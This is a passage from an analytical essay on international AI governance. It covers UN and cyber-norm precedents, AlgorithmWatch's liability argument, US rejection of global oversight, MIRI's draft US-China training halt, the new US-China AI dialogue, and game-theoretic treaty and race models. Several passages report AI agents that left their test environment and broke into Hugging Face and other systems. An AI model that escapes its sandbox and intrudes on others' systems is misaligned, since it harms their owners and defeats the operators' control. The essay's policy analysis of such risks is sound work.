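Definitions are also less of a problem than McBride and Thierer suggest, at least for the dangers that prompted the Call. People will keep disagreeing about whether a chatbot's political answers are fair, but hardly anyone would say an agent behaved acceptably when it left its test environment and broke into another company's servers. A body that deals only with such failures needs much less agreement about values.

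### Years of talks, and laws that already exist

International rules on cyberattacks are a discouraging precedent. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, recounts their history. A UN group of government experts first met in 2004, spent a decade establishing that international law applies in cyberspace, and in 2015 produced 11 voluntary norms, such as not attacking critical infrastructure. The next group broke down over self-defence and the laws of war, and in 2018 the General Assembly set up two rival processes, one sponsored by Russia and one backed by the United States. In 2021 both reaffirmed the same 11 norms, and the permanent body that followed still can't bind anyone.

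Those talks included the main adversaries. A body without them might move faster, since fewer members could block it, but it would achieve less. The article adds that a regime without China would look like a Western club and might lead China to build a rival bloc with its own standards. Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* notes more generally that the UN designed many of its procedures in the age of telegrams.

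AlgorithmWatch's director, Matthias Spielkamp, applied the complaint about delay to the Call. He welcomed the wish to protect society but warned of time-consuming sham solutions, according to the Swiss news site cash.ch. Negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years, he said, during which the companies could carry on undisturbed. He also thinks politicians are losing control over the companies and mistake this for losing control over the technology. The EU and the US government could act today, he said, by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking, and by making developers liable. He believes the irresponsible behaviour would soon stop if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

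Spielkamp (2026) had set out the reasoning behind this a week before the Call, in *Künstliche Intelligenz ist kein Naturereignis*. The United States has some of the world's strictest cybersecurity laws, and earlier governments abused them to threaten activists with draconian sentences. Yet when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff apparently had no such sentences to fear. He quotes Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, who points out that an AI agent needs computing power, energy, money and access rights, all of which people grant. On this view, an agent with wide powers and no supervision is a failure of corporate governance.

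Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks from powerful AI seriously, but they object to extreme claims that distract governments from holding people responsible.

Spielkamp is right that governments needn't wait for a treaty, but prosecution may be harder than he suggests. The main American hacking statute generally applies to people who intentionally access a computer without permission, so prosecutors would have difficulty using it if OpenAI's staff didn't intend the break-in. A civil claim for damages looks more promising because it can rest on carelessness. Neither prosecution nor civil liability does much about a danger so large that no company could pay for the damage or nobody would be left to sue.

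His comparison with nuclear weapons also partly weakens his argument. He writes that when early-warning systems failed and brought the world close to war, nobody blamed the weapons, and people tried to build mechanisms of control. Some of those mechanisms were treaties that took years to negotiate.

European enforcement also risks American retaliation. AlgorithmWatch's *Über 40 NGOs fordern klare Haltung gegenüber US-Drohungen* (2025) describes how more than 40 organisations and individuals urged the Commission to stand firm after Washington threatened sanctions unless the EU weakened its digital laws in favour of American companies. Leicht expects the Commission to give in when enforcement starts to hurt. If he is right, AlgorithmWatch's alternative faces the same obstacle as the treaty it criticizes, though he is giving up too early on the one instrument Europe already has if AlgorithmWatch's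 view is correct.

Negotiations make the world less safe only if they displace something better. Leicht gives two ways this could happen. The safety movement has few capable people and limited money, so those who spend their time on treaties can't spend it on national defences. And advocates who ask a government to sacrifice its interests for the world lose credibility when they later advise it on anything else. Both seem plausible for small advocacy groups. They apply less to governments, where the diplomats who negotiate at the UN are rarely the people who would investigate OpenAI. The Commission, for example, signed the Call and can still enforce the AI Act.

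The greater danger is probably political, because a minister who has signed a declaration can claim to have acted, and a company can ask governments to wait for an international standard. Governments can guard against this by passing or enforcing national rules while they negotiate, and by treating any agreement as an addition to those rules. There is some evidence that different kinds of AI diplomacy can proceed at the same time. The Center on International Cooperation describes progress in a single September week among like-minded states, between the United States and China, and in the UN as a whole. Not every agreement takes a decade, since the negotiation after Chernobyl took five months. The Indian Express credits even the slow cyber talks with giving governments a common language and a habit of consulting each other.

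### Backlash in Washington

On 23 September 2026, two days after the launch of the Call, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the meeting that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control", repeating what Trump had told the General Assembly the day before. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* also quotes Kratsios as saying that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", but by sovereign nations, responsible companies and people who refuse to live in fear.

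Kratsios didn't object to dialogue, but he warned against letting it "drift towards global governance" and saw no reason to pause development, according to Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). He said American legislators would regulate for Americans, and other governments should do the same for their own people.

The speech clearly shows that the administration refuses, but it doesn't show that the Call caused the refusal. Kratsios had already told a UN meeting in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He said much the same in India in February 2026, as The Telegraph India reported in *We reject global AI governance*. The position was at least a year old when Norway and Finland launched their text.

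Leicht, who wrote before the Call, could answer that earlier campaigns had already done the damage. He argues that foreign rules influence American companies best when few people notice them. Mid-level officials work out the details, companies build compliance teams, and by the time politicians object, the rules are hard to remove. He thinks Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, succeeded in roughly this way. Safety groups instead announced that they meant to constrain the United States from outside, which invited a public rejection. He doubts that even a Democratic administration would welcome such constraints now.

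That last claim weakens part of his case, because a narrow body can't ruin the prospects of a wide agreement that had no chance anyway. In the earlier example, a wide agreement that includes the superpowers is worth ten times as much as a narrow one. If the chance of getting the wide one was only 5%, losing that chance would cancel half of what the narrow body is worth. The loss outweighs the gain only if the backlash lowers the chance by more than 10 percentage points, so the chance must have been above 10% to start with.

 

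Backlash could also weaken safety laws in the United States. Leicht reports that safety advocates there often have to defend themselves against the charge of importing European ideas. If that charge led Congress to reject a bill requiring safety tests, a body that could only write recommendations would have done far more harm than good. But Leicht names no bill that failed for this reason, and California passed SB-53 despite the association with Europe. Within days of Kratsios's speech, the administration also agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents and announced a voluntary accord with American technology companies. Neither step is regulation, but the Call evidently didn't prevent either.

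Not all the developers have hardened their positions along with their government. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic addressed the same Security Council meeting and urged international cooperation. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) described the heads of major AI firms as pleading for controls. But a company gives up little by making such speeches, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called the fears overblown.

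A firm that cooperates too eagerly may also get into trouble with its own government. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that after Amodei called for a slower pace of development, Trump wrote that his administration had "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and singled Amodei out by name. An American company might therefore share less with a foreign institute than it would like, particularly if the institute has recently annoyed the White House.

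China, by contrast, doesn't oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), so the backlash argument applies mainly to the United States. Members can lower the risk of backlash by regulating what firms sell in their own markets, which is close to what Kratsios told them to do. But the earlier threat of sanctions over Europe's digital laws suggests that the United States may still retaliate if those rules cost American companies money.

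## The case for starting with the United States and China

In the same week that Kratsios rejected a global regulator at the UN, his government was negotiating with China about AI. People who hold the third position think the effort should go into negotiations like these. In their view, an agreement is worth having only if it begins with the two states that host frontier development. Other countries can join later or help bring the two together.

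The argument rests largely on how long a halt in AI development would last. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty supplied the verification rules for the middle-power agreement, estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not restrict anyone else, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A pause by every country except these two would gain no time, because the leading developers would continue. The estimates are rough and a year old, but their ranking of the three options would change only if a third country came close to the frontier.

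### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think that the halt in their draft might have to last for decades.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its governing Executive Council. The Council could later admit other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI. The drafters want to keep it small because every extra member makes the rules harder to change. A technical body under the Council would run the inspections. In an emergency, it could also tighten limits immediately for 30 days, unless the Council objected.

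The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Smaller training runs are free of both.

The agreement's upper limit is strict enough that it would have prohibited training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

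To enforce the limits, members would have to know where the chips are. They would search for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory onward. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a generous estimate, the 16 together would take two years to reach the upper limit but only a week to reach the lower one. The chip rule therefore protects the ban fairly well but the approval requirement much less.

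The agreement would also forbid some research, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the required computing falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and the limit would no longer stop anyone from building it. Members would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, which is feasible partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. This still looks like the weakest part of the plan, because ideas are harder to track than chips and researchers can take them abroad.

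The drafters concede that banning research is normally a bad idea and that governments could abuse the monitoring. They also say the political will doesn't exist yet, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Which countries could stay out

Critics object that a country outside the agreement could still build superintelligence. MIRI replies that a coalition doesn't need every country if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them, and cloud access to the chips. Outsiders couldn't buy the chips or the machines for making them, and they couldn't secretly rent the coalition's chips because monitors would check what each cluster was doing. The chips outsiders already had would wear out or become obsolete.

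This works only if the right countries are inside. The supply chain is so narrow that a few American, Taiwanese, Dutch and South Korean companies dominate its most difficult steps. MIRI's reasoning leads to roughly the following division:

| Who stays out | Can the plan work? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A state with few advanced chips | Yes | It can't train a frontier model in a reasonable time |
| A state with very many advanced chips | No | It could train dangerous models itself or let others do so |
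| Taiwan, the Netherlands or another key supplier | Probably not | It could equip the outsiders |
| The United States or China | No | It could continue frontier development at once |
| A member that withdraws | Only if it first gives up its dangerous hardware | It may leave with more chips than any outsider has |

The draft gives a departing state 12 months to help neutralize its chip clusters, but a superpower might not comply.

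Even non-member countries with few chips would cause problems. Members would have to pay to monitor them, which might deter small countries with little intelligence capacity from joining. Researchers could move to non-member countries, and a member could secretly send its own forbidden work there. MIRI proposes forbidding members' citizens and companies from assisting such research anywhere, arresting people who do, and paying former AI developers to work on something safer. Non-members that joined would get access to the coalition's computing for useful purposes, while those that moved towards superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, and in extreme cases the seizure or destruction of their hardware.

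Better methods would also slowly erode the coalition's advantage. An outsider with a hundredth of the computing power it needs would close the gap in about four years if it improved its methods threefold each year. But it takes the whole world's researchers to achieve that rate, and MIRI expects that a rogue state with few chips would take much longer. So the claim about partial membership seems right for a limited period, if both the United States and China are members. It doesn't support a coalition missing either country, even a large one.

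### Why rivals might agree

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the plan to wartime alliances between enemies. Britain and the Soviet Union fought Germany together despite Churchill's lifelong hatred of communism, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. The essay argues that Washington and Beijing would also cooperate if they thought superintelligence was at least as dangerous as the Nazis.

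These examples show that deep distrust doesn't rule out cooperation. But neither Churchill nor Stalin could hope to own the German army, whereas each superpower can hope to own the superintelligence. Because the danger is also the prize, a leader who doubts the danger even slightly has a reason to keep going. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's name for AI.) The essay accepts that people may dispute whether the threat is clear, external or even possible to defeat, and that coalitions last only as long as the threat does. The Chinese civil war, for example, resumed soon after Japan's surrender. A halt might have to last decades, so it needs a more durable basis than a shared threat.

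A narrower bargain would require much less of both sides. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds that the major powers already worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators can't control. It also finds that their domestic rules use similar tools, including tests before release and prompt reports of serious incidents. For example, a June executive order directed American agencies to design a scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, and the Shanghai AI Lab's framework requires tests for extreme risks.

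This is decent evidence that the two governments could understand each other's rules, but weaker evidence that they would accept obligations to each other, especially as the American scheme is voluntary and rejects licensing. It also doesn't make MIRI's treaty much more likely, because the article describes a rough consensus that special scrutiny should begin at about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, while MIRI would ban training at 10²⁴.

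### What the two governments have agreed so far

The United States and China held the first session of a new AI dialogue during trade talks in New York and Washington in September 2026. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the dialogue, according to China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) in *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*. The two sides agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents and to meet again by the end of November. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese side calls it the China-US AI Dialogue.

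The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face got into a Chinese power grid, Washington would need a quick way to convince Beijing that this was not a US attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction for such cases, and the investor Stephen Wu, who asked what counts as an "incident" and who would answer the call.

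Chinese negotiators seem to have had similar questions. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* is a post by 玉渊谭天, an account with links to Chinese state media. After talking to people involved, the account wrote that the November session should take up specific problems. The two sides would need to define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a government that doesn't report. The account also called for more countries to have a voice.

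Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would be a useful commitment, but there is little evidence for it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks included it. The Chinese account mentioned preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control but, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out, named no limits on military systems. No one has said whether an officer must approve each strike or only the whole operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how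 it would monitor compliance.

Presidents Biden and Xi set a precedent in November 2024 when they agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more operations, if both governments understand it as he does.

It isn't clear whether the promised November session took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but neither government seems to have published a result by early December. They may have met without announcing it, or postponed the session. Either way, there is no public definition of an incident, no deadline for reporting one, and no named contact on either side.

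Meanwhile the rivalry continued. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026) reported the Chinese commerce ministry's complaint that such rules are meant to suppress China's AI development. The ministry also objected to the US Treasury's sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups. Bessent runs the Treasury and also leads the AI dialogue.

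Placing the dialogue inside the trade talks helps because senior officials already meet there regularly. But the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 unless the two sides extend it, and an angry government could cancel the AI meeting along with the rest of the talks. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings as calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Nothing the two governments have announced so far suggests otherwise. They have made a start on sharing information, but not on standards, verification or restriction.

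### The cyber precedent

Supporters of this position can point to the UN talks on cyberattacks, which began in 2004 and had produced 11 voluntary norms by 2015. The Indian Express concludes from them that states reach such norms only when the main adversaries take part. Russia, China and the United States all accepted the 2015 text, which still stands. Under its norms, states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, and should report software vulnerabilities responsibly. Australia could cite the norm on territory to Washington after an OpenAI agent got into its health statistics. The American government would probably be excused this time because the norm covers only what a state knowingly allows, but that excuse would be weaker if the same company did it again.

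But the case shows only that including rivals can produce norms, not that leaving them out produces nothing. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime, which opened for signature in 2001, binds dozens of states although Russia and China never joined. The United States did join, so the convention is no precedent for a body that lacks both superpowers. The UN talks, by contrast, include all the major powers but have produced no binding rules in more than 20 years.

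The Indian Express article recognizes that AI is moving too fast for another process like that. It still calls for involving China early, partly because companies across Asia, Africa and Latin America already build on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Rules for Western developers alone would not cover those models. But the article says middle powers should start building arrangements that both superpowers can join later, rather than wait for them. This conflicts with the view that only Washington and Beijing can begin.

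### Britain and the G20

Even if the two superpowers have to start, other countries can act as brokers. Chatham House's December article on safer AI, for example, urged Britain to use its G20 presidency, which it takes over from the United States for 2027, to lead on guardrails against loss of control. The United States, China, India and the EU are all G20 members, so nobody has to persuade the main developers to join a new body. But the G20 leaves out most countries, including Norway, which helped to launch the Call.

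Britain has already hosted a similar meeting, the Bletchley summit, where the United States and China both signed the declaration. It also did not join the Call for Control, which might make Washington more willing to accept it as host.

The current G20 presidency shows how hard this would be. According to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German investor site's report based on the South China Morning Post, Washington has shortened the December summit's joint agenda on trade, energy and finance. The main event is a separate meeting between Trump and Xi in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which will cover AI regulation among other subjects. That fits the administration's preference for dealing with Beijing directly. G20 leaders also work by consensus and their declarations are not binding, so the United States could block any text it disliked or sign one that had no effect.

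A broker would therefore do best to offer help with something both countries already say they want. The missing definition of an "incident" is an obvious candidate. The GCSP article suggests one that includes the theft of a model, an autonomous cyberattack that causes harm, and a significant loss of control, with about 72 hours to report it. Britain could ask technical experts from both countries to test that definition on the Hugging Face attack and see where they disagree. This would give the two countries a basis for deciding what to report over the hotline, though it would be much less than a guardrail against loss of control. It would also give other G20 members a reason to ask for the same reports.

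### If they never agree, or agree only for themselves

The position is weakest if it means everyone else should wait. MIRI itself warns that its agreement gets harder to enforce as methods improve and chips spread. If the computing needed for a dangerous model falls by two-thirds each year, a threshold of 16 chips for inspections today would have to drop below two after two years. A government that postponed all its own efforts until Washington and Beijing were ready could find that it was too late for the treaty too.

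Incident reports and tests in neglected languages are useful even if the United States and China never agree, so there is little to gain by waiting for them. The claim that nothing is worth having without the two countries is therefore too strong. It does seem correct, though, that nobody can halt frontier development without them.

A deal that served only the United States and China is at least as likely as no deal. They might promise to warn each other about runaway agents but not to warn other countries, such as Australia. According to GCSP, Bessent spoke in May of a joint protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. That is sensible, but the same controls could later keep those models from countries that merely compete with American and Chinese companies. Frudd reported that Trump told Fox News he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if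 it destroyed trillions of dollars of value. That condition could exclude most rules that would slow development.

A selfish agreement can still make other people safer. If the two superpowers reduce the chance of an accidental war or of losing control of an AI system, Kenya benefits even though it had no vote. But they could also use safety as a reason to divide the technology between themselves, and MIRI's draft could allow this. The two states with the strongest existing models would keep them, set the limits, and judge when development may resume. Other countries would face export controls until they joined. The draft offers them technical assistance, shared costs and access to computing in return, but a two-member Council could reduce all of these.

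States essential to the chip supply chain have more bargaining power than most, because the plan would probably fail without them. The Netherlands or South Korea could demand a seat on the Council before agreeing to restrict its exports. Norway and Kenya couldn't, so they have reason to want a body in which they already have a vote, even if it can do much less.

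## Whether a partial agreement can hold and change what outsiders do

A vote in such a body is worth little if the other members drift away, or if its rules change nothing in Washington and Beijing. Economists have worked on both problems since the 1990s, mostly with pollution in mind. They start from the fact that no authority stands above governments to make them join a treaty or keep to it, so a treaty has to be "self-enforcing". *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) sets out the two usual tests. No member can do better by leaving, and no outsider can do better by joining. (The second test sounds odd for a treaty whose members want company, but it only marks the point at which membership stops growing.)

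### Why so few states join

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that such treaties can achieve little when many countries share the resource at stake. A simple version of his model shows why. Each of *N* states can take some costly action, such as reducing its pollution. Acting costs the state *c* and gives a benefit *b* to every state, including itself. If *b* is smaller than *c*, no state acts alone. If *c* is smaller than *N* × *b*, all of them would gain if everyone acted. A group of *k* members finds it worthwhile to act together once

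*k* × *b* ≥ *c*,

and the smallest *k* that meets this condition is the size of the stable agreement. With ten states, a benefit of 1 and a cost of 2.5, that size is three.

| States that act | Gain for each member | Gain for each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 7.5 | no outsiders |

If one of the three members left, the agreement would collapse, because the other two would each receive 2 at a cost of 2.5 and would stop acting. The leaver would lose its gain of 0.5, so it stays. An outsider that joined would raise everyone's benefit from 3 to 4 but bear the cost of 2.5, leaving it with 1.5 instead of 3. The seven outsiders therefore stay out, and each gains six times as much as a member. Together the ten states gain 22.5 out of a possible 75.

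Even with 100 states, the stable group has only three members, and the world misses a much larger gain. A higher cost of acting does bring in more members, but only because the agreement is then barely worth having. With ten states and a cost of 9.5, the group needs all ten, and each gains 0.5.

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) got a similar result for countries that choose how far to cut their emissions. When the countries are identical, stable groups contain only two or three of them, however many there are in total. When they differ in size, the largest pairs up with the second largest. This suggests that a deal between the United States and China is more likely to hold than a treaty with fifty signatories.

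### When the outsiders hold most of the risk

The ten states in the example are identical, but the states involved in frontier AI are very unequal. Suppose instead that two of the ten produce 90% of the danger and the other eight share the remaining 10% equally. Action by all ten is still worth 10 to each state. If only the eight small states act, every state gets a benefit of 1, but each of the eight gives up 2.5, so no agreement among them can hold. If each state that acts gives up only 0.3, a group of three is stable, but it removes less than 4% of the danger.

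The leakage formula gives an equally modest result for an agreement that does hold. If members account for 10% of the activity and halve it, and 40% of what they give up moves elsewhere, the worldwide reduction is

10% × 50% × 60% = 3%.

Stopping all the leakage would raise the reduction to 5%. If one superpower joined, bringing half of the remaining 90%, the reduction would be 16.5% even with the leakage. Membership therefore matters much more than preventing leakage.

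Members of an agreement that no superpower has joined would therefore do well to look for benefits that don't depend on how much of the danger they account for. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, distinguishes agreements whose benefits reach everyone from those whose members can keep the benefits to themselves. Cleaner air reaches everyone, but a government can lower a tariff only for its treaty partners. Incident reports can work like the tariff. If members exchange them through a closed channel, a country has to join to receive them and gains nothing by staying out.

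Some safety knowledge does the most good when outsiders have it. Withholding a test that catches dangerous models might attract new members, but it would also leave OpenAI and DeepSeek without the test. Members could sensibly publish the tests and share confidential details of incidents only with each other.

### How a race differs from pollution

A country that burns less coal may lower the world price and lead others to burn somewhat more, but it gives them no reason to race. With frontier AI, one developer's restraint can change what the others hope to win and what they fear, so leakage can exceed 100% or fall below zero. If outsiders responded to the cut in the example by adding 120% of what the members gave up, worldwide activity would rise by 1%. If they instead cut as much as the members did, it would fall by 10%.

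Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled such a race. Each of *n* teams has some capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' "enmity" *e* measures how much each would hate to see a rival succeed, from 0 (it doesn't mind) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If no team knows how capable anyone is, each chooses

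*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. Here *μ* is the top of the range of possible capabilities. When it is low, cutting corners gives a team a bigger advantage. With *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is as follows:

| Teams in the race | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

The model contains no treaties, so applying it to one takes some interpretation. If members take their own developers out of the race, the remaining teams become more careful, because each expects to win more often and has more to lose from its own recklessness. This supports restraint by members even if the outsiders don't join. It also counts against a middle-power coalition pooling its resources to build its own frontier AI model, since this could turn a two-team race into a three-team race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed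 of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who likewise found that splitting an industry among more developers shifts its resources toward speed.

When the teams know one another's strength, however, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team and on the enmity between teams, not on teams further back. A company in Paris or Toronto that is well behind can therefore withdraw without making the leader any more careful.

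If the leader slows down, a rival that was out of contention gains a reason to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calls this case "Subversion". The frontrunner pauses because it fears a catastrophe, and the laggard takes a small chance to overtake it. The worry that restraint gives outsiders more reason to race therefore applies mainly to a superpower that pauses alone, or to an agreement that includes one superpower but not the other. It is a weak objection to a pledge by Norway, because outsiders would gain little from Norway's restraint.

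A leader that pauses may lose less of its lead than it fears. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts the American lead over China at around seven months. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates that a leader six months ahead could stop completely and stay in front for about 12 months. In his model, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. If so, MIRI's estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months could be too pessimistic, although Gan fitted his numbers to a scenario and did not measure them. He also finds that some domestic speed limits raise the worldwide risk, because they slow the leader late in the race, when a less careful follower can catch up.

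Restraint has the opposite effect if developers race mainly because they fear one another. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses the label "Trust" for the situation in which both superpowers prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each worries that the other will keep racing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model when two rival firms would hold back without a treaty. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, mutual racing no longer makes sense. In between, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

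Outsiders to the race could have some influence in that middle range. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, and middle powers can pay for safety research without anyone's permission. This is only a partial remedy, because in the model a race can still happen even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found, by contrast, that more information can increase the danger. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster in their model rises from 50% to 67% when the teams learn how capable they and their rivals are. But their teams choose a safety level only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep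 watching each other and can change speed. Real companies release several AI models a year and follow their competitors closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer model seems the better guide. A body that could reliably tell each side that the other had slowed down would be useful, but it would need access to the developers' unreleased models.

### Waiting until enough states have joined

A minimum participation clause prevents free-riding only if the other states really would abandon a good agreement because one state refused to join. Suppose the ten states in the first example agree that nobody acts until all ten have joined. If they keep to that rule, each state gains 7.5 by joining and nothing by refusing. But if one state refuses, the other nine would still gain 6.5 each by going ahead without it, and the state that refused would gain 9. A government that expects the others to go ahead anyway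 therefore has a good reason to refuse.

This threat is more believable for a treaty that restricts frontier AI, because such a treaty isn't a good agreement without the United States or China, and its members lose little by dropping it. Scher and colleagues hold that any agreement is viable only if both countries are parties. That condition amounts to a participation clause that names both countries, and it gives each of them a veto.

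An entry-into-force clause based on GDP or population, like the 20% thresholds in the middle-power agreement, avoids giving individual countries a veto, but the treaty can then take effect while most of the danger comes from countries outside it. For a treaty that restricts training, a threshold based on advanced chips would make more sense. A scheme for sharing incident reports hardly needs such a clause, since two countries can start one.

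### Making it costly to stay out

Members can also penalize outsiders. In the ten-state example, a state that joins an existing agreement loses a net 1.5, so any penalty above 1.5 for staying out would make joining worthwhile. Suppose each member closes its market to outsiders, and each closure reduces an outsider's payoff by 0.3. Three members can impose a penalty of only 0.9, which is too small to make anyone join, but six can impose 1.8, which leaves every remaining state better off joining.

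A participation clause helps an agreement grow from three signatories to six, because the first to sign can wait until there are six before they act or penalize anyone. Barrett reached a similar conclusion about trade sanctions in 1997. If enough states take part, the threat of losing trade can keep every state in without members ever having to carry it out.

Nordhaus applied this idea to climate policy. Members of his "climate club" would all charge at least an agreed price for carbon dioxide emissions and put a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. His example has a carbon price of $25 a ton, and all the other rich countries have joined. The United States would then gain or lose the following amounts each year, in 2011 dollars:

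| Tariff on non-members | If it joins | If it stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$1.2 billion | +$7.0 billion | −$8.2 billion |
| 4% | +$35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion | +$44.1 billion |

Even a small tariff can thus make joining clearly better than refusing. Nordhaus modeled 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff for 15 regions. No region joined without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, tariffs of 3% or more secured all the possible gains from cooperation. At $100, even a 10% tariff didn't get every region to join, because some would rather pay the tariff than make such expensive emissions cuts.

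Those results suggest a similar limit for AI. A company would probably accept a few weeks of testing to keep its European customers. But the drafters of the middle-power agreement accept that a superpower close to superintelligence might not stop for any economic penalty. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the more general point that careful developers gain a competitive advantage only if developers lose more by breaking the rules than by following them.

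The club also attracts members through the trade gains they make by taxing imports from countries still outside. These gains account for about 70% of the change in the American position. Refusing AI services brings no such gain, and a hospital that can't buy the best model is worse off. Without the trade gains, the United States would still come out $7.4 billion ahead by joining, so the penalty alone is enough to make joining worthwhile in this example. But Nordhaus assumes that nobody retaliates, and he would amend trade law to forbid it. Washington has already threatened sanctions over Europe's digital rules, so the members of a club that regulated American AI companies could not make the same assumption.

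*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a version of the club for AI. Democracies would admit AI agents to their markets only if the provider could verify that the agents were safe, and would block uncertified ones at a digital border. Cryptographic records would show which version of a model had done the work. The proposal seems to depend on the world's largest markets acting together, and it would be much weaker if the United States, the largest, stayed out.

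A condition on AI services also covers only what companies sell. Nordhaus makes a similar point about charging for the carbon in traded goods, which would barely affect American coal-fired power because the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity. AI services cross borders far more easily than electricity, but the condition would still miss models that a company uses only in its own laboratories. To influence how companies handle those models, members would have to attach conditions to wider trade, which would be harder to defend legally and more likely to provoke the US government.

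Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that strong trade restrictions may be neither credible nor legitimate. He recommended separate but linked agreements for individual greenhouse gases. AI negotiators could likewise draft separate agreements on incident reporting, testing before release and limits on training. A dispute over sanctions for breaking the training limits would then not delay incident reporting.

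### Paying states to join

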